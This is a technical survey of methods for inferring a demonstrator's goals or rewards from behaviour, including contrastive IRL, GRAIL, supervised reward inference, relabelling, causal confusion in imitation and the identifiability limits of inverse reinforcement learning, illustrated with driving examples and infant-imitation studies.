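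The last condition is that each goal is as common in training as in use. GoalKDE doesn't meet it, because it picks training goals the machine has seldom visited, while the benchmark sets the distribution of test goals. A machine that has practised driving to the station and the hospital equally often will therefore rate the hospital as more likely after one left turn, even for a driver who nearly always goes to the station. An observer who knows how often the driver goes to each place can correct this by multiplying the network's odds by the driver's usual odds. A long, clear demonstration would usually outweigh the error.

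The pseudocode draws the goals for each training batch from states the agent reached later in the same attempt, then passes the same batch to the inference network, where those goals serve as labels. The critic needs goals drawn this way, but the proof requires the inference network's labels to be the goals the agent was *aiming for*. Reached states and intended goals can differ greatly when a goal is hard to reach. Suppose each try in the two-state example succeeds one time in twenty and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent always aims for $s_2$, two thirds of the labels for its tries would still be $s_1$. A network trained on them would learn where the agent is likely to be, which is the confusion the method is meant to avoid. The pseudocode may just be imprecise, because the main text describes the loss with the intended goal.

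### Adding up the evidence step by step

The inference network doesn't take in the whole trajectory at once. It makes a separate prediction from each state and action, and the method multiplies the predictions:

$$q_\xi(g\mid\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{T}q_\xi(g\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Statisticians call this a *mean field* approximation. It needs fewer parameters than a network that reads whole trajectories, and it can start estimating the goal before the demonstration ends. Wantlin and colleagues claim that models of this form always include the true posterior, "without loss of generality". Their derivation starts from the correct formula, which contains the prior $p(g)$, but the last line omits it. The claim therefore holds only if all goals are equally likely beforehand, or if the individual predictions can share one copy of the prior.

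They can't do so if the network learns from one step at a time, as the pseudocode describes, because every prediction then contains the whole prior. Suppose the station is the driver's goal on 19 mornings out of 20, and the driver begins with three steps equally likely under both goals. The odds should stay at 19 to 1, but multiplying the three predictions gives $19^3$, or 6,859 to 1, so the observer becomes more certain with every uninformative step.

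Equal priors don't remove the problem entirely, because each prediction also reflects how often the agent visits the state under each goal. In the two-state example, suppose the practising agent takes the best action for its goal 90 per cent of the time and practises each goal in runs of 100 steps. When its goal is $s_2$, it needs two tries of $a_2$ on average to get there. When its goal is $s_1$, it chooses $a_2$ only a tenth of the time, but it stays in $s_1$ for so long that it also makes nearly two such choices per run. A network trained on these steps one by one therefore learns that $a_2$ favours neither goal. After three tries of $a_2$, it gives about even odds, when the correct odds are 729 to 1 for $s_2$. With practice runs of ten steps, three tries would still favour $s_2$ by only about 15 to 1.

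In principle, a second network that sees only the state could correct both errors. Dividing each prediction $q(g\mid s_t,a_t)$ by the second network's prediction $q(g\mid s_t)$ removes the prior and the effect of visits, leaving only the evidence from the choice of action. The observer would then multiply by the prior once. In the two-state example, this restores the ratio of 9 for each try.

The shape of the predictions causes a different kind of error. For each step, the network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, or bell curve, over goals. A product of Gaussians is also a Gaussian, so it has a single peak, at an average of the means weighted towards the narrower curves.

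Suppose one shop is 5 kilometres west of a junction and another is 5 kilometres east. A driver approaches from the south, and the first ten steps fit both shops equally well. The best-fitting Gaussian for each step has its mean at the junction and a standard deviation of 5 kilometres. Combining all ten gives a curve with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.6 kilometres. The junction now looks about 150 times as probable as either shop, although nobody wants to go there, and a machine that pursued the most probable goal would stop at the junction.

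The error shrinks once the driver turns. A prediction with a standard deviation of half a kilometre has as much weight as 100 of the earlier ones, so a few such predictions are enough to move the peak to the right shop. The averaging is therefore most harmful when the recording stops early or the demonstration remains ambiguous to the end.

Wantlin and colleagues discuss neither the repeated prior nor the single peak. In every environment they tried, the step-by-step network inferred goals better than one that read the whole trajectory. They attribute this to the step-by-step network being easier to train. The result helps someone choose between the two networks, but it doesn't support the claim about the true posterior, because a badly trained network can do worse than a simpler one that is wrong in theory. The tests also favoured the step-by-step network. When an agent reaches its goal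 and stays there, most of its steps point to the same place, and counting visits to that place helps the inference.

### Tests with simulated robots

The main experiments used three simulated robots. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a point on a disc. Pusher is a larger arm that pushes an object to a place on a surface. Ant, the four-legged robot, walks to a point on a circle around its starting position. The machine practised for 20 million steps with Reacher, 60 million with Pusher and 30 million with Ant.

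To produce demonstrations, Wantlin and colleagues trained an expert for each robot on goals from the test distribution, then sampled 2,000 goals and recorded the expert pursuing each one. They measured success by an *imitation score*, the imitator's return divided by the expert's average return.

Contrastive IRL scored higher with all three robots than the two main competing methods, FB with its averaging method and a nearest-neighbour rule. The nearest-neighbour rule finds the state in the demonstration most similar to the current one and copies the action the expert took there. It did adequately with Reacher but scored below 20 per cent with the more complex robots.

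The comparison with FB tests more than goal inference. FB usually trains on a large existing dataset, but here it had to collect its own data, and the researchers acknowledge that better exploration might have helped it. When they gave FB the goal that contrastive IRL had inferred, it did better than with its own averages but still worse than contrastive IRL. So contrastive IRL's advantage comes partly from better inference and partly from better control of the robot.

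Taking the last state of the demonstration as the goal was also a strong baseline, since all three robots can stay at their goals. This makes the main experiments a weaker test of the theory, because a network that had learned nothing about difficulty would presumably also have scored well by predicting the last state.

Jumping is a better test, because the last state doesn't show how high the robot was trying to go. Once the researchers added velocity and height to Ant's goals, contrastive IRL came closer than FB to the running and jumping experts. This took 600 million steps of practice, 20 times as many as for position alone. The result is better evidence that the network infers goals the last state doesn't reveal, but it covers only a few tasks with one robot.

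Another experiment gave the policy the true goal to find the source of the remaining errors. The score on Pusher rose considerably, so most of the shortfall there came from inferring the wrong goal. The policy still fell short on Ant, probably because GoalKDE had led it to practise different goals from those in the test. On Reacher, practising its own goals worked nearly as well as practising the test goals, and sometimes better.

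The 2,000 demonstrations make the scores fairly precise for each trained model. But the researchers trained each model from only one random starting point, and results in reinforcement learning can vary noticeably between training runs. The goal-reaching experts also came from the same family of algorithms as the imitator, so the tests don't show how well the method would infer a person's goals.

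### Learning the demonstrator's habits

A machine that practises alone learns how *it* would reach each goal, but it would never discover people's habits this way. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery are equally short, and this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. If they set off east, an observer who knows about the habit will infer that they are going to work, while one who considers only distance will consider both destinations equally likely.

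GRAIL learns such habits from demonstrations labelled with their goals. It trains a separate imitation policy $\pi_g$ for each candidate goal, then compares the actions in a new recording with the actions that each policy would have taken:

$$S_g=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\pi_g(s_t)-a_t\rVert^2$$

The observer chooses the goal with the highest score. The formula ranks goals by likelihood if the demonstrator's actions scatter around each policy's action with the same Gaussian spread. Every goal then has the same normalising term, so the observer can ignore it. However, the score isn't a probability, and it doesn't account for how common each goal is.

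Elhadad and colleagues turned the example into a small grid with one goal in the upper right corner and another in the lower right. Their demonstrators went up first to reach the upper goal and right first to reach the lower one. GRAIL identified every goal from the first 20 to 40 per cent of each path, giving it an F1 score of 1. F1 combines the share of each goal's cases that a method finds with the share of its guesses that are right. The comparison method, GRAQL, uses reinforcement learning to learn the value of each action for each goal. It scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about the same as guessing, because its trained agents mostly went right first for both goals. Because the researchers designed the demonstrators' habit so that the first move would reveal the goal, the test shows that GRAIL can use a habit but not how much real habits would help.

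The table gives F1 scores from the same grid with other demonstrators. Some took shortest paths, and others made needless turns on the spot before each move. GRAIL's policies came from either behavioural cloning or adversarial imitation.

| Demonstrators | Candidate goals | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
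| Needless turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest paths | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Shortest paths | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Shortest paths | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Learning from demonstrations helped most when there were many goals and the demonstrators behaved oddly. GRAQL did better with two goals and little evidence, and it beat cloning whenever the demonstrators took shortest paths. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between the ten test runs, so only the larger ones mean much.

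Cloning also took only about 5 seconds of training per goal, compared with 300 for GRAQL, and needed only seven demonstrations of each goal. But someone has to supply those demonstrations and repeat the training for every new candidate goal. The largest test had six goals. Contrastive IRL can return any point in a continuous space as the goal, including places no demonstrator has visited.

### Demonstrations that never reach the goal

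People can also show what they want without doing it, for instance by pointing at a shelf. Their path then ends somewhere other than the goal, and no model of efficient goal-seeking will explain it. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) deal with this by assuming nothing about how behaviour relates to goals. They collect behaviour on many tasks with known rewards and train a network to predict the reward of any state from that behaviour.

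As in contrastive IRL, each training example pairs an intention with the behaviour it produced, so the network accounts for easy and hard goals without calculating $Z_g$. Contrastive IRL generates its examples through its own practice, so they show only its own way of doing things. Supervised Reward Inference needs labelled tasks, but it can learn whatever the demonstrators actually do. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predicted rewards approach the average reward under the true posterior. An agent that maximises this average does as well as the observed behaviour allows.

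The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the goal, without touching the object. The researchers scored each policy by how close the object was to its goal on average, where 1 means at the goal throughout and 0 means no closer than at the start. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Behavioural cloning and two adversarial methods scored zero or slightly below. Those methods are meant for demonstrators who perform the task, so their failure reflects how much this problem differs from ordinary imitation, not the quality of the methods.

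In another, deliberately misleading set of demonstrations, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal, on the opposite side of the workspace. A visit count would put the goal on the wrong side, but the network learned to reverse the reflection. When the task was just to move the arm to the goal, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for those trained on the true rewards. The imitation methods scored between −0.9 and −1.8, meaning the arm ended up much further from the goal than it began.

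Schwarzer and colleagues also trained a version that predicts the goal's position instead of a reward. The table compares the two versions on the mirrored demonstrations.

| Task | Training tasks | Predicting the reward | Predicting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 1,280 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Reaching | 80 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Picking and placing | 1,280 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Picking and placing | 80 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

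With few training tasks, predicting the goal worked much better than predicting a reward function. The researchers' explanation is that a small error in a goal moves the arm slightly off target, whereas a small error in a reward function can create a false peak that reinforcement learning finds and exploits. The comparison isn't quite even, because the goal-predicting version used the simulator's built-in controllers to act on its predictions, while the reward-predicting version needed reinforcement learning to produce its policies. Predicting goals also requires knowing in advance that a position is the right way to describe the task.

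Predicting rewards has an advantage over predicting goals when a demonstration is ambiguous. The version that predicts goals learns to minimise squared error, so if two shops are equally likely, it will predict the junction halfway between them, just as a single Gaussian would. The average of two reward functions still has a peak at each shop and no reward at the junction. An agent that maximises this average will go to one of the shops and be right half the time.

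Supervised Reward Inference works only if people behave the same way when the system is used as they did in training. A network trained on mirrored demonstrations would send the arm to the wrong side if someone demonstrated the goal directly. The labelled states also need to cover the places the agent might go, since many of the method's failures came from false peaks in regions missing from the training data.

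## Copying actions, copying outcomes and pursuing the inferred goal

An observer who has to do the task next can reproduce the demonstrator's actions, the result of those actions, or the result the demonstrator intended. When a demonstration succeeds, the actual and intended results are the same. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of how dogs react to people, explains that a successful demonstration therefore can't show whether an imitator has understood the intention or is only responding to the result. A failed demonstration can show this because the two results differ.

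### One failed attempt, copied three ways

Suppose a child watches an adult grip a toy dumbbell by its two ends and pull. One hand slips off, and the adult puts the toy down, still in one piece.

| What the child copies | What the child does | Machine method that does the same |
|---|---|---|
| The actions | Pulls and lets one hand slip off | Behavioural cloning |
| The result reached | Leaves the dumbbell in one piece | Relabelling the attempt with its final state |
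| The result intended | Pulls the dumbbell apart | Goal inference followed by planning |

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed failures like this to 18-month-olds. He assigned 40 children to four groups of ten and used five objects that he had built himself, so no child could have seen them before. One group saw the adult succeed at each task, for instance by pulling the dumbbell apart or pressing a button with a stick to sound a buzzer. Another group saw only failures. The adult's hand slipped off the dumbbell, and the stick landed to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. The adult performed each demonstration three times in about 20 seconds, without talking about the task or showing disappointment. The child then had 20 seconds with the object. Two control groups saw neither the act nor an attempt at it, to check whether the toys themselves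 suggested what to do.

The children who had seen only the adult's failed attempts performed the acts the adult had intended. Counting where the stick touched the box would have given the button a count of zero, and copying the adult's movements exactly would have missed the button again.

The misses fell on different sides of the button, so a child might have found the target from the pattern of movements without thinking about what the adult wanted. Meltzoff tested this in a second experiment with a mechanical device that traced the same movements as the adult's hand. Children who watched the device didn't produce the intended acts, which suggests that the pattern of movements wasn't enough. But the device may also have puzzled them or discouraged them from joining in, so the result is weaker evidence that children who watched the adult were reasoning about a mind.

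Another task combines an accident and an intended act in one demonstration. In the version in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, an adult flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a purple button and says "There!", and a door opens to show a fish. Children pass if they press the button without flapping the lid. In earlier research, they passed at 12 months. The adult's words make this easier than Meltzoff's test, where children could infer the intention only from the movements. Children also pass if they clearly try to press the button but aren't strong enough, so the scorer also has to infer an intention from a failed attempt.

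### When the method may matter

When a demonstrator uses an odd method, an observer may have to work out whether it is necessary. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2002, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free when 13 of the infants watched, but for the other 14 she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69 per cent of the first group used their own foreheads, compared with 21 per cent of the second.

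Bayes' rule can produce this difference. Suppose an infant starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a hand would work just as well. An adult with free hands who knew this would use her forehead perhaps 2 per cent of the time, whereas an adult who needed to use her forehead would do so 95 per cent of the time. Seeing the adult use her forehead then changes the odds to about 5 to 1 that the forehead is needed. If her hands are holding a blanket, she would use her forehead in either case, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 that a hand would work just as well.

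The infants' behaviour fits this account only partly, because all of them also touched the lamp with their hands. Those who copied the head movement evidently hadn't concluded that hands were useless. Distraction is a simpler explanation. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* reports that scientists in Leipzig repeated the experiment and concluded that a distraction had probably caused the difference. Infants who were busy looking at a blanket, for example, would have learned less about the head movement. However, 12-month-olds in another experiment showed the same pattern when a barrier limited the adult's choice of method. A barrier can also be distracting, and the original percentages represent only 9 of 13 infants and 3 of 14, so the evidence for rational imitation at this age is far from conclusive.

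Older children often copy steps that visibly do nothing, such as tapping the lid of a transparent box before opening a door in its side. Psychologists call this *overimitation*. A child who wanted only the prize inside could skip the tap, but tapping takes almost no effort, and a child who has seen the box opened once can't be sure the tap is useless. The child may also think that tapping is the proper way to open the box, in which case the tap is part of the goal.

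### When more information makes a copy worse

Behavioural cloning learns which observations accompany each action, but not which of them the expert was responding to. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on the whole view, including the dashboard, learns to brake when the light is on, while an identical network trained with the dashboard hidden learns to brake for pedestrians. Both networks reproduce the recorded actions well, but only the second can drive the car.

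Suppose the driver brakes once in every 100 steps of a recording, for ten steps. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of braking and the first step after it, so it agrees with the driver 98 per cent of the time. A network that watches the road and misjudges three steps in 100 agrees only 97 per cent of the time. But if the rule controls the car, the car never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

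De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*. They produced it deliberately by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. In the video game Pong, for example, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. They also tested two other games and two simulated control tasks, each time comparing these networks with identical ones trained on the same demonstrations without the previous action. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. When the networks acted themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action played worse than the other network, even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

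They found the same pattern in earlier results from a simulated city, where one network knew the car's recent positions and another didn't.

| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out actions (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures vary a lot between runs, but the network with less information also did better on the other measures of driving. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the difference, since it would have made predictions on the held-out recordings worse. The earlier researchers hadn't tested for causal misidentification, so that explanation is inferred from the pattern of results.

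Removing every suspicious input would discard useful information, because recent positions also show how fast the car is going. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset that the expert actually used. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets, so the method runs the policy with only a sample of them, records each score, and fits a weight for how much access to each input raises the score. It then samples more of the promising subsets. An alternative version asks the expert what to do in states where the candidate policies disagree.

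Both versions need something that recordings don't contain, either an expert who can answer questions or a score for the task. A score already gives the machine at least part of what an observer would be trying to infer. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) trains from recordings alone, but in a narrower case, where the misleading clue is assumed to be the previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the fact that designers can usually choose where a demonstration starts. No earlier action can have influenced the first observation, so any link between that observation and the expert's first action must have another source. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert.

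A machine that plans for a goal doesn't make this particular error. If its goal is to reach the station without hitting anyone, and it has a correct model of the car, it can work out that braking prevents a collision and the dashboard light doesn't.

### Treating every result as intended

A machine that copies outcomes can relabel its failed attempts and learn from them. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) turns relabelling into a complete training method. The machine picks a goal, tries to reach it, and then relabels the attempt with the states it actually reached. Each action becomes one example for every later state, showing how to reach that state in the number of steps it took. An attempt with 50 steps provides 1,225 such examples. The machine trains its policy to imitate them, makes new attempts with the improved policy and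 repeats the process. The method doesn't need an expert or any estimate of an action's value.

The method trains a policy to be at the goal when time runs out, so a slow route is as good as a quick one if both fit into the time. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, every relabelled attempt is then a perfect demonstration, because the machine can reach the same state again by repeating the same actions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in such a world the best clone of the relabelled attempts is also the best goal-reaching policy, provided that the attempts tried every action in every state. Small errors weaken this guarantee. If the policy's action probabilities are off by up to 0.01 at each of 50 steps, its chance of success may be up to 0.5 below the best possible.

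When luck affects the outcome, the clone may not choose the best action even with unlimited data. Let $b(a\mid s)$ be the share of attempts that took action $a$ in state $s$, whatever their original goal, and let $p(g\mid s,a)$ be the share of those that went on to reach $g$. A perfect clone of the relabelled attempts is then

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\frac{b(a\mid s)\,p(g\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}b(a'\mid s)\,p(g\mid s,a')}$$

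The clone's probability of choosing an action depends on the action's success rate and on how often the machine tried it. Suppose a good action reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent of the time, but the machine tried the bad one nine times as often. Each then accounts for half of the successes, so the clone chooses them equally often and succeeds half the time.

Relabelling can even make an optimal policy worse. Suppose that, in thick fog, a driver who turns right at the crossroads reaches the station 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up at the hospital, while turning left has the opposite odds. The machine already turns right for the station and left for the hospital, and it practises each equally often. After relabelling, a fifth of the trips that reached the station are trips that turned left for the hospital and missed it. The clone therefore turns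 left one time in five when its goal is the station, and its success rate drops from 80 per cent to 68 per cent. Further rounds don't help, because they produce the same proportions again.

The lost drivers in this example reached the station by luck, but relabelling treats their trips as expert demonstrations of how to get there. If the machine had cloned only the trips that reached their intended destination, it would have kept turning right. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that their method improves a lower bound on the success rate when luck is involved, but the gap between the bound and the true rate can be large. They show that the gap due to relabelling disappears as the share of attempts that need a new label approaches zero, but in the fog that share is 20 per cent.

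The same confusion arises when the label is a score instead of a place. Suppose one option pays £5 for certain, while a gamble is equally likely to win £10 or lose £15. Every recorded gain of £10 came from the gamble. A machine that copies what people did before they gained £10 will gamble and lose £2.50 on average, although the certain option would have paid it £5 each time.

Ghosh and colleagues designed their method for a machine's own attempts. An observer who applies it to someone else's failure discards the evidence of what that person wanted. The observer would treat a failed attempt to pull a dumbbell apart as a demonstration of how to keep it in one piece. Eysenbach and colleagues' method instead relabels an attempt with the task for which it would be good behaviour. This can avoid the problem if "pull the dumbbell apart" is among the tasks and its reward gives credit for trying.

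### Carrying an inferred aim into a changed world

As with the closed road, inferring an expert's goal helps most when the environment changes, but how much it helps depends on the kind of reward the observer infers.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare copying and planning when the dynamics change. Their copying method finds the policy whose occupancy of state-action pairs in the new world is as close as possible to the expert's in the old one. Their planning method starts from the fact that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. It takes the average of all the fitting rewards within a bounded set, which they choose so as not to favour any policy in advance, and plans with that. For an expert who always takes the best action, the average has a simple form after rescaling:

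$$\bar r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the expert visited } s \text{ and chose } a\\ 0 & \text{if the expert visited } s \text{ and chose something else}\\ 1/A & \text{if the expert never visited } s\end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the number of available actions. For an expert who follows a soft version of the best policy, the average is the logarithm of the probability of each action.

They tested both methods on a 10 by 10 grid in which the new world reversed the four direction controls, so that pressing "left" moved the agent right. The methods produced similar policies, in which the agent tried to return to states the expert had visited and repeat the expert's actions there. The copying method sent the agent to the places where the expert had spent the most time, while the planning method sent it to any place the expert had been. When an obstacle cut the agent off from some of these places,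 the copying method sent it round the obstacle. The planning method did so only with a discount factor of 0.99. With a factor of 0.9, it sent the agent to visited states on the near side.

Two simpler approaches did badly. Cloning the expert's policy in the reversed world produced fairly meaningless behaviour, and planning with an arbitrary reward that fitted the demonstrations led to behaviour that had little relation to the expert's. All of these results are pictures of the policies, with no true reward to score them against, so they show how the methods differ but not which one serves the expert better.

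A smaller example shows why planning with an inferred reward can still fail to pursue the expert's goal. Suppose a corridor has four squares, with a wall behind the first. The expert starts in the first square, presses "right" three times and stays in the last. In a world with reversed controls, pressing "right" in the first square pushes the agent against the wall. The averaged reward pays 1 for this at every step, which is the highest possible reward, so the agent never moves. The copying method still goes to the last square, because with a discount factor of 0.95 the expert spent 86 per cent of its time there. An observer who has inferred "reach the last square" presses "left" three times and stops. (Without the wall, a planner with the averaged reward and the same discount factor would also go to the last square.)

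The averaged reward does poorly here because it favours pressing a particular button in a particular place, and the change reversed the buttons. A goal is a place, so it still applies after the change. The goal's advantage in a new world therefore comes from assuming that the expert cared about states, which the demonstration alone doesn't prove. The difference wouldn't matter in the original world. Lazzati and Metelli show that, if their model of the expert is right, planning with the averaged reward there gives a policy that is also best for the expert's true reward.

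### Combining a known goal with known dynamics

A machine may have demonstrations of a goal and demonstrations under particular dynamics, but none that combine the two. For example, it may have to make a robot with weak motors walk, using only recordings of that robot running and of a robot with strong motors running and walking. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains two networks for this kind of problem. The first produces a description of a state that depends on the dynamics but varies as little as possible across goals. The second produces one that depends on the goal but varies as little as possible across dynamics. The reward for a new state is the sum of two similarities: how closely its first description matches that of experts with the same dynamics, and how closely its second matches that of experts with the same goal.

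The networks compare a state only with expert states from the same *phase* of the task, such as standing, walking or running. Without phases, a robot that is still standing up could get a low reward because it doesn't resemble a running expert. Training alternates between the networks and the learner's policy, as in adversarial imitation.

On four simulated robots, ConTraIRL's policies earned between 93 and 97 per cent of the expert's return in combinations for which they had seen no full demonstrations in training. An earlier method with a single shared description earned 50 to 57 per cent, although it matched ConTraIRL when only the dynamics changed. Two other methods earned 88 to 92 per cent, so ConTraIRL's advantage over them was modest. Its advantage was larger in simulated care tasks, where a robot arm had to feed someone, give them a drink or scratch an itch with obstacles in new places.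 ConTraIRL succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the next best method.

These results required some expert data from the new situation, so the machine also received a fifth of the states from an expert's trajectory in the target combination. The table shows what share of the expert's return a running robot earned as Gui and colleagues provided fewer of these states.

| Share of the target trajectory provided | ConTraIRL | Best of the three other methods |
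|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.06 |

None of the methods transferred without states from the target, and Gui and colleagues say that this case is outside the scope of their work. The descriptions of goals and dynamics weren't fully separate either, as a simple classifier could identify the goal from the dynamics description 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. The machine also receives labels for the goal, the dynamics and the phase, so it learns what each goal requires without having to infer which goal the expert had. Separating goals from dynamics helped in these tests, but a machine that can watch a person in one world and act for them in another is still some way off.

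### When copying is safer

If the world hasn't changed and the copy is accurate, copying achieves the same return as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator wanted. Pursuing an inferred goal works only if the inference is right. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that the driver is going to the station, and a car that copies the driver's turns fails only on days when the road is closed. Copying is then more reliable if the road is closed on fewer than one day in ten. The comparison also depends on how bad each failure is. A copying car might just stop at the barrier, while a car with the wrong goal takes its passenger to the wrong place.

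Causal misidentification limits this advantage, because a clone may end up in situations that the expert never met, even if the world hasn't changed. For example, a driver's clone that watches the brake light starts to see different things from the driver as soon as it fails to brake. Copying therefore requires the clone to stay close to the situations in the recordings, as well as an unchanged world.

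Copying can also preserve constraints that nobody mentioned. Someone cooking dried kidney beans boils them hard for ten minutes, which destroys a toxin, before turning down the heat. An observer who infers that the goal is soft beans might simmer them gently from the start to save energy, and make people ill. An imitator who copies every step gets safe beans without knowing about the toxin. Similarly, a lorry driver may take a longer route because a bridge can't bear the lorry's weight, but a planner that knows only the destination would take the bridge.

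As Lazzati and Metelli point out, a cloned policy may break constraints that appear after the demonstration, because it has no way to choose a different action when the usual one is no longer allowed. A planner can account for a new constraint if someone states it, but may violate an old one that only the demonstrator knew.

The demonstrator's alternatives help indicate which steps to keep. If the cook has a slow cooker and still boils the beans first, the extra effort suggests that boiling matters. If the cook has only one hob that won't turn down, boiling the beans is weak evidence that the step is necessary, and an observer would need to ask or watch someone else cook. Similarly, when an adult touches a lamp with their forehead even though their hands are free, the choice suggests that using the forehead matters.

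## What behaviour alone cannot settle

An observer who knew what someone would do in every situation might still be unable to tell what they wanted, because different rewards can lead to the same choices. This is true even if the observer knows how the person's goals lead to choices. If the observer doesn't know that, the doubt is much greater, because an odd choice may come from an unusual goal or a mistake.

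### Different rewards, same choices

Ng and Russell noticed that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. The softmax choice model rules this out, because with zero reward the driver at the crossroads would turn right half the time instead of 88 per cent.

The softmax model can't rule out *potential shaping*, which changes a reward without changing anyone's choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

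$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where the potential $\Phi$ can be any number for each state. Entering a state adds its discounted potential, and leaving it subtracts the same amount. Over a whole trip only the potentials of the first and last states remain, so every trip between the same two places gains or loses the same total.

Suppose each place's potential is minus the number of minutes the driver needs to reach the station from there. Without discounting, the rewards change as follows.

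| Stretch of road | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn, to the next junction | −3 | 0 |
| From there to the station | −1 | 0 |
| Left turn, to the next junction | −1 | −2 |
| From there to the station | −5 | 0 |

A driver with the original reward dislikes every minute on the road, while a driver with the shaped reward dislikes only the first stretch of the left-hand road. Both prefer the right-hand road by 2 units, so both turn right 88 per cent of the time, and we cannot tell them apart however many ordinary mornings we observe. We could tell them apart if roadworks added five minutes to the first stretch of the right-hand road. The driver who dislikes every minute would then turn left 95 per cent of the time, while the other would still turn right 88 per cent of the time.

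An observer who picks the wrong one of these rewards will therefore plan badly once the roads change. Skalse and Abate consider the three usual models of how a person chooses: always taking the best action, softmax, and maximum causal entropy. They prove that even if one of these models describes the person perfectly, the reward inferred with it may have the wrong optimal policies in a world with different dynamics.

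They also prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by some combination of three changes. These are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. In the café with the prize draw, someone who values the prize at 5 and someone who values each coffee at 0.005 gain the same on average from buying a coffee, so they behave identically.

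### What a list of goals removes

Most of this ambiguity disappears if the observer considers only goals as candidates. This excludes a reward of zero, and it rules out rescaling because every goal has the same reward of 1. Skalse and Abate note that shaping never turns a reward for a single transition into a reward for a different one. Considering only goals also excludes a driver who dislikes a stretch of road, though such a driver may exist.

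A recording cannot distinguish between goals that call for the same steps throughout. The driver probably wants to reach the station only to catch a train to the office. As with the island family's bridge crossings, watching more ordinary mornings does not change the relative odds of the two goals. The ambiguity is harmless on most days, but during a rail strike a car given the station as its goal will take its passenger to a locked gate, whereas one given the office will take the motorway. To tell the two goals apart, the observer needs either a recording that continues beyond the station or a morning on which the goals call for different turns. The driver may in turn want to reach the office only to earn a salary, so a longer recording can raise the same question.

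An observer who assumes one goal per trip also can't describe someone who drops a child at school on the way to the station. The observer can allow for an extra stop, as Baker and colleagues' subgoal model does, but then a wrong turn past the swimming pool may look like a visit to the pool.

### Preferences and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. The paper uses the term *planner*, $p$, for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The observer sees the policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner and a reward $R$ that together produce it, so that $p(R)=\pi$.

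For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, there is a planner that produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. The proof of this theorem uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. If a driver always turns right, for example, any reward function can be paired with a planner so that the pair predicts every turn.

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
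|---|---|
| To reach the station | Takes the best road |
| Nothing | Turns right regardless |
| To turn right, for its own sake | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid turning right | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To stay away from the station | Takes the worst road |

Watching the driver in more places can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The wrong explanation could also lead to a large loss. They use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible.

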